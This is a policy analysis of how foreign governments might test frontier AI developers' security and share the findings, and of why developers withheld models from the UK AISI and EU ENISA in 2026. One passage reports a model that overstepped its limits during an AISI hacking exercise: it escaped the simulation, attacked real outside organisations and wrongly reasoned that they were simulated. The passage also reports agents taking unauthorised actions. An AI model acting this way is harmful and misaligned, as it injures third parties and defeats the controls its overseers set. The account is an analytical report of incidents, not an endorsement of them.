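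A clause would help, but mostly as a political promise. Under the 2008 Act, a disclosure by an intelligence service for its proper functions does not breach any duty of confidence or any other restriction, "however imposed". A court would therefore probably not stop GCHQ from sharing the report or order it to pay compensation afterwards. GCHQ's director could write the promise into the agency's internal rules on disclosure, which staff must follow. Only Parliament could make the promise binding on future directors.

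A strict clause would also put others at risk. If the NCSC could tell nobody outside GCHQ, it could not warn the gateway's maker, and the Canadian hospitals would remain exposed. Google should want the clause to let the NCSC report a flaw in another company's product to that company at once, without naming Google. The maker would not need to know where the testers had found the flaw, and GCHQ would lose the chance to keep it secret.

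The exception is the hardest part to draft. If the NCSC saw criminals using the same flaw to shut down a hospital in Toronto, it would have an overwhelming reason to warn its Canadian counterpart, and it could do so by describing the flaw and the signs of an attack without mentioning Google. An exception for "national security" would allow much more than this warning. A foreign service copying frontier model weights would threaten the security of several countries, so an official could cite the exception to justify sending allies the whole report.

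Google could ask for an exception limited to an attack that was under way or about to begin. A senior official would have to give written reasons, remove the company's name where possible and tell Google within a fixed time. Because the messages would be secret, Google could not check that these conditions were met, but the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) could, since it already oversees the equities process.

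### If France tested Mistral

France is outside the Five Eyes, so it has no general duty to share what its agencies learn with the alliance. If ANSSI tested Mistral, the French government could decide case by case whether to tell anyone else. ANSSI does no spying, so its findings would not automatically reach an intelligence agency as the NCSC's would, though France could still pass them to its intelligence services.

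France shares intelligence with the United States. President Obama said in *The President's News Conference With President François Hollande of France* (The White House, 2014) that the two countries' military and intelligence staff "cooperate every day". If France told the NSA about a weakness at Mistral, Britain might learn of it too, because the 1950s UKUSA text requires each partner to make the results of its dealings with third parties available to the other. France could insist on originator control to prevent this, but the NSA would then have to choose between its promise to France and its older promise to Britain.

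Being outside the partnership does not protect Mistral from its spying. The UKUSA agreement treats France as a foreign country, and the partners can share French companies' messages if they contain information of value. The only American promise to France on record came in June 2015, the day after newspapers reported that the NSA had spied on French presidents. Obama told Hollande that the United States was not targeting his communications and would not do so, according to The White House's *Readout of the President’s Call with French President Hollande* (2015). That promise did not cover French companies.

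Mistral would therefore have more to fear from a British test than Google would. The declassified agreement covers information about foreign communications organisations, their procedures and equipment, and an NCSC official could stretch that to include a French AI company's network. Britain would then arguably have a duty to share the finding with the NSA, but it would have no such duty for a finding about Google. Mistral could avoid this by relying on France instead, though the NSA could still try to get the same information directly.

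### The case for sharing

Sharing can also benefit the developer. As with mutual recognition, if four allies accepted one British report, Google could avoid four more tests. Shared warnings could also help labs protect themselves. A foreign intelligence service that recruited a cleaner at a lab in London might try the same at another lab in San Francisco, which would know to look out for it only if someone passed on the warning.

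Assessors could report a method of attack on an AI developer without naming the developer. The cyber agencies of all five countries took this approach in May 2023, when they published a joint description of how Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, hid inside American infrastructure networks. The description listed the commands that defenders should look for but did not name the organisations the group had broken into.

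*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) contains the best-developed proposal for deciding which information to share and which to withhold. It mainly covers model testing, and sharing with the international network of AI safety institutes, a larger and less trusted group than the Five Eyes. Thurnherr's test is whether the information includes sensitive or proprietary research, and whether a leak could increase national security risks. Under this test, the institutes should share information if the answer to both questions is no and sharing would do some good. If the answer to either is clearly yes, they should withhold it from the network for now.

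| Thurnherr's category | Her examples | What might belong here from a security assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an incident | The method of testing, and a common scale for grading defences |
| Decide case by case | Detailed evaluation methods, results from before a launch shared after it | Anonymous lessons about how testers got in, after the developer has repaired the fault |
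| Do not share by default | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, unreleased models, proprietary details | Network diagrams, lists of flaws, names of staff, a working route to the weights |

The right-hand column applies her categories to security assessments. Her own closest example is a report of a cyber incident at a developer. She would not share this with the network, because a leak could reveal the company's weak points and make its models easier to steal. She accepts that governments might share such material with particular trusted allies, or in less detail with more countries. Britain and the United States are the obvious pair of trusted allies, so her argument alone would not keep a finding about Google from reaching the US government.

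Thurnherr also warns that companies may stop cooperating if an institute shares their information too widely, especially when the law does not require them to provide it. A government that passed on one developer's report without permission might gain a useful warning but lose the chance to run several later tests. It is therefore in Britain's own interest to keep its promises to developers, even though the 2008 Act would let it break them.

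Her paper gives one reason not to rely on a single shared result, however trustworthy the partner. She thinks several institutes should examine some findings independently, because a shared method can leave them all with the same blind spot. In a security assessment, the British team might never think to test whether an intruder could get in through the cleaning contractor, and its four allies would accept a report with that gap. For the most valuable developers, governments could share the method and let a second team choose its own route in, but that team would then also know how to break in.

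## Why developers refuse or limit assessment by a foreign state

A developer that worries about where a foreign agency might send its findings can usually refuse the test. Since 2024, developers have withheld models from British and European agencies, provided them late or offered older versions. Almost all the recorded cases concern access to models. No developer is publicly known to have accepted or refused a foreign government's simulated attack on its network, so the model cases are the closest evidence of how one might react.

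### The dispute of 2024

At Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies supported government testing of new models, but the wording was so loose that none clearly promised to hand over a model before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to launch new models without having given Britain's institute early access. Anthropic had done the same with its latest models in March. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that pre-release testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

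Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, said companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's principal relationship was with the American institute. He objected both to the number of tests and to a foreign government running them.

The number of tests was the easier problem to solve. In June 2024 Anthropic gave the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart. The two institutes ran joint tests later that year.

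### ENISA's five-month wait

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it would give the model only to a limited set of partners, for defensive security work, because it was so much more capable than its predecessors. AISI had access and published its results that month. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The exercise measured the model's hacking skill and did not involve Anthropic's own network.

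ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had no access. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that in May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission asking it to change that. Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a hearing, citing short notice. Days later, George Osborne, a former British chancellor who was leading OpenAI's talks with the Commission, offered it access to one of OpenAI's new models. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, saw this as OpenAI presenting itself as the alternative to its rival.

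In June Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos, and the talks turned to how the European side would keep the model secure. In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, Pisonero Hernández quoted a person close to the talks who wanted a framework "guaranteeing secure access" first, and an ENISA source who said nothing was confirmed. The American export order then cut off all foreign users. ENISA had probably only been offered access by then, since it does not seem to have started testing.

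ENISA began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos. The agency had received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. The Commission has not said whether political pressure, or the legal powers it gained on 2 August, made any difference. The export order took up part of June and the two sides had to agree on security arrangements, so the wait does not prove that Anthropic was stalling. But OpenAI's speed suggests that a willing company could satisfy ENISA quickly.

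### Mythos 5.1 and the releases that followed

In August Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Sandle of Reuters that AISI had early access to almost every frontier model under voluntary agreements. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported this a week later and added that Anthropic had given comparable American organisations access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays the sources' account of concern inside the British government and AISI. At least one outside evaluator, METR, tested the model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

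Companies had already kept major models from AISI before launch in early 2024, and Google did so with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, although the Financial Times called this case the first. This case was new because the company had regularly shared its models with AISI and now withheld one, apparently while still sharing with AISI's American equivalent.

Anthropic gave no reason. Its launch announcement, quoted by Stan, said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the American government to widen access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Cabinet Office spokesperson as saying that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only the week before.

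On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request with the companies' launch of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before Politico's report.

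The White House reportedly dropped the request in October. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, adds that Narayan had lobbied for the change and that it also covered Google DeepMind. The Straits Times noted that the companies and the president's representatives did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. On 9 November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and invited organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for access (Anthropic 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), shows that the model's system card has a section on AISI's testing, so AISI had probably regained early access by then. It is unclear whether AISI also tested GPT-6.2 or Google's Gemini 4 before release.

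| Release in 2026 | Model | Did AISI have early access? | Did ENISA have access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Yes | No |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Yes | From 10 September |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | Reportedly not | Not by mid-September |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Within about a week of release |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly not, at the White House's request | Unclear |
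| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Probably | Unclear |

### Six possible reasons

Companies rarely explain a refusal, so most of the reasons below come from officials, researchers or the circumstances:

- **The cost of repeated tests.** Each agency wants staff time, a working copy of the model and answers to its questions. Clegg gave this reason openly in 2024.
- **Trade secrets.** An evaluator with deep access could learn how a company trains its models and pass that on, deliberately or by accident.
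- **Legal and political risk at home.** An American company that shares a model abroad might break an export order or anger officials whose goodwill it needs.
- **The foreign agency's intelligence role.** The agency might have spies as colleagues or share what it learns. The AI Security Institute lists informing allied governments about new capabilities among its tasks.
- **The foreign agency's power as a regulator.** Officials could use what they find to justify a fine or a ban.
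- **The agency's own weak security.** A thief who could not break into the developer might break into the tester.

### RUSI's study of outside access

The best evidence on the last reason is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for RUSI by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026). It drew on 39 experts, including staff of AI developers, and on three online workshops held between October and December 2025. Google supported the project. The study covers only closed models and private or independent evaluators, not government regulators, so its findings apply to AISI or ENISA by analogy.

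They describe a stalemate in which developers restrict access because they fear a leak, and evaluators then lack the information to assess the models properly. The EU's code of practice promises evaluators "sufficient access" without defining it, and companies vary widely in what they allow, with some giving almost no outside access to unreleased models. Without a common standard, a company can honestly believe it has offered enough while the evaluator thinks it has offered very little.

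The study sorts the dangers of outside access into seven categories:

1. theft of the model
2. reconstruction of its capabilities
3. manipulation of the model
4. bypassing of its safeguards
5. accidental exposure
6. compromised login details
7. access that persists after it should have ended

The last three require no bad intent from the evaluator. An honest tester can lose a laptop, or keep a working password because someone forgot to cancel it.

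Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the first, the evaluator can only put questions to the model and read the answers. The second adds partial information about the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and some ability to retrain it. The third includes the weights, the training data and the company's internal documents. Hurel and colleagues also rate the severity of each danger for six types of access and match the dangers with technical, procedural or contractual safeguards, assigning each safeguard to the developer, the evaluator or both. The underlying principles are common in security work. People should get only the access they need, for only as long as they need it, and plans should assume that someone will eventually break in.

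This weakens the case for refusing all assessment on security grounds. If the danger depends on the type of access, a company that distrusts an agency's computers can let its testers query the model through an interface without handing over the weights. The study's list of risks is incomplete by its own account, and Google, which helped pay for the study, has an interest in how people define reasonable limits. But the central point does not depend on Google's good faith, because an evaluator that never has the weights cannot leak them.

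### Which reasons fit the cases

A good explanation should account for Anthropic sharing Mythos Preview with AISI in April but withholding Mythos 5.1 in September. It should also explain why AISI got Mythos months before ENISA, and why OpenAI was more forthcoming than Anthropic with both agencies.

| Reason | AISI accepted in April, refused in September | AISI ahead of ENISA | OpenAI more open than Anthropic |
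|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of repeated tests | No | Partly | No |
| Trade secrets | No | No | No |
| Risk at home | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Intelligence role | No | No, it predicts the reverse | No |
| Power as a regulator | No | Yes | No |
| Agency's weak security | Yes | Possibly | No |

Cost is a weak explanation because AISI had already tested several Anthropic models, which should have made another test cheaper. Anthropic also found time for METR to examine Mythos 5.1. Trade secrets are no better an explanation, since they were as valuable in April as in September.

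Anthropic went to AISI before ENISA, even though AISI employs former intelligence officials and has links to GCHQ, while ENISA mainly advises and coordinates. Fear of spies was therefore not decisive, perhaps because a tester who only queries a model learns little that would help a spy get into the company.

Regulation better explains developers' decisions in the spring. AISI cannot fine anyone, whereas ENISA works alongside a Commission that can. But OpenAI faced the same Commission under the same law and volunteered access in May. Its commercial interest in looking helpful while European politicians were criticising its rival may have outweighed any fear of enforcement. Regulation also cannot explain why Anthropic changed its mind about AISI, because Britain gained no new power over the company between April and September.

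Only two reasons fit that change: AISI's own security and the risk at home.

In July, AISI's testers set Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network but left its internet connection on, as was their standard practice then. In nine of 43 attempts the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's own researchers found that the model had tried to attack outsiders through the software they relied on. When they recreated the exercise, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). AISI published its first report on 4 August, four weeks before Anthropic withheld the next model. A cautious company might well have wanted AISI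 to change its procedures before it shared another model.

The timing suggests a link, but AISI had also caught OpenAI's agents taking unauthorised actions, and OpenAI still gave it GPT-6 Astra. The mistake was not unique to a foreign government either, as IT Pro has traced similar incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to the private testing firm Irregular. Most importantly, Anthropic's announcement limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, which excluded even foreign bodies that had never had an accident. ENISA received the older Mythos 5 the following week, but not the new version.

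A limit based on nationality suggests Washington's influence. Anthropic had known since June that the Commerce Department could cut off its foreign users overnight, and it had promised to work with officials on protocols for future models. OpenAI had less reason for alarm recently, although in June the administration had asked it to restrict GPT-5.6 to approved partners, the first time the American government had asked a company to limit a model before launch (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). AISI's name reappeared in the system card for Mythos 5.2 a month after the White House reportedly relented.

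Nobody has confirmed that officials told Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Butcher writes that a White House order prompted the decision, but other reports describe a request, and Politico revealed it more than three weeks after the launch. A senior official told Politico that reviewing models first had been American policy "with every new frontier model". If so, either American officials had finished reviewing GPT-6 Astra before AISI received it, or OpenAI had not followed the policy. Anthropic may have limited Mythos 5.1 on its own initiative to avoid another clash. Pressure from Washington, direct or anticipated, is still the most likely explanation, and AISI's July accident may have made it easier for Anthropic to go along.

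### How critics and forecasters responded

Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported British fears that only Washington would review frontier AI in future. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, had expected this. He called the Mythos 5.1 decision "just the start of what is to come" and thought it unserious for Britain to build a strategy on AISI beyond the next two years. He thought Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and can see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

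The October reversal counts against McBride's forecast, at least in the short term. It weakens his argument less, because the White House's wishes determined when AISI lost and regained access, and Britain had to lobby to get it back.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI. If he is right, an American review cannot fully replace a British one, and a company that skips AISI to avoid duplication may miss the better test. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. A British law would have strengthened AISI's position in September, but it would also have given Anthropic a duty to share the model that conflicted with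 an American request to withhold it.

The American lawyer Preston Byrne blamed Britain's regulation of online speech and suggested that a less censorious country might get software sooner. Those rules were already in force in April, when AISI had Mythos Preview, so they do not explain the change. They may still hurt Britain politically in Washington.

### If the company's own defences were under test

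A test of a developer's own defences would help it more than another test of a model, because learning of a proven route to its weights would help it far more than learning of a way round a chatbot's safeguards. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian in October that the companies lack security "that would prevent an adversarial country from stealing the models", as Butcher reports. AISI is not known to have attacked any developer's network, so this is an expert's opinion, but it agrees with RAND's judgment in 2024. Companies already value hearing about faults found in model testing. AISI's team took about six hours to coax hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, The New York Times reported, and it shares such problems with the developer.

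However, a developer could buy the same service from a private firm, which would strengthen most of its reasons for refusing a foreign state.

The agency's intelligence role would probably be the main reason for developers to refuse or limit a security assessment, though it explains almost none of the model cases. A signals intelligence agency might keep a vulnerability for its own use or pass the report to its partners. Anthropic's tolerance of AISI's links to GCHQ is therefore weak evidence of how the company would treat the NCSC if NCSC testers were trying to reach the weights.

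Trade secrets would also matter more in a security assessment than in tests that only query a model, which expose none of the company's code. In Hurel and colleagues' scheme, assessors get documents describing the security architecture and full access to the computing infrastructure only at the third and deepest level, and a serious penetration test would require that level. The usual compromise, in which the developer offers an interface and keeps everything else private, would leave security assessors with almost nothing to assess.

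A regulator's presence would also be more awkward for a developer. Whether a model's dangerous answer breaches a legal duty depends on the safeguards around the model, but a server that leaves the weights unprotected is much closer to a plain breach of the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. A developer might therefore accept assessment by AISI, which cannot punish it, and refuse the AI Office even if both proposed identical tests.

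The tester's own security would still matter, but the risks would be different. In the July accident a model escaped from its exercise, which is a danger in a security assessment only if the assessors use AI agents. With human testers, the relevant risks on RUSI's list are compromised logins and access that outlasts the test. An agency that stored a record of Google's weaknesses on a poorly protected computer would be an easier target than Google. Britain could meet this objection by having its testers work on Google's premises, leave their notes there and surrender every password on the last day. ENISA's talks over secure access to one model took months, so officials would need to settle these terms long before a test.

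Clegg's complaint about repeated tests also has more force for simulated attacks. Model tests recur with every launch, but each is short compared with a simulated attack, which European bank supervisors require to last at least 12 weeks. A few trusted employees also have to manage the whole exercise in secret. Three governments running separate attacks in one year could exhaust those employees and create three sets of dangerous notes. A shared exercise modelled on the joint testing of 2024 could avoid this if the governments can agree on who carries out the attack.

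Legal risk at home is the only reason that looks weaker in the written rules than in practice. American export rules cover little of what a security assessor would see, apart from some source code and the model weights. But Anthropic appears to have complied with the White House's September request, which had no legal force. A developer that depends on Washington's goodwill would probably postpone a British test if an official phoned to ask.
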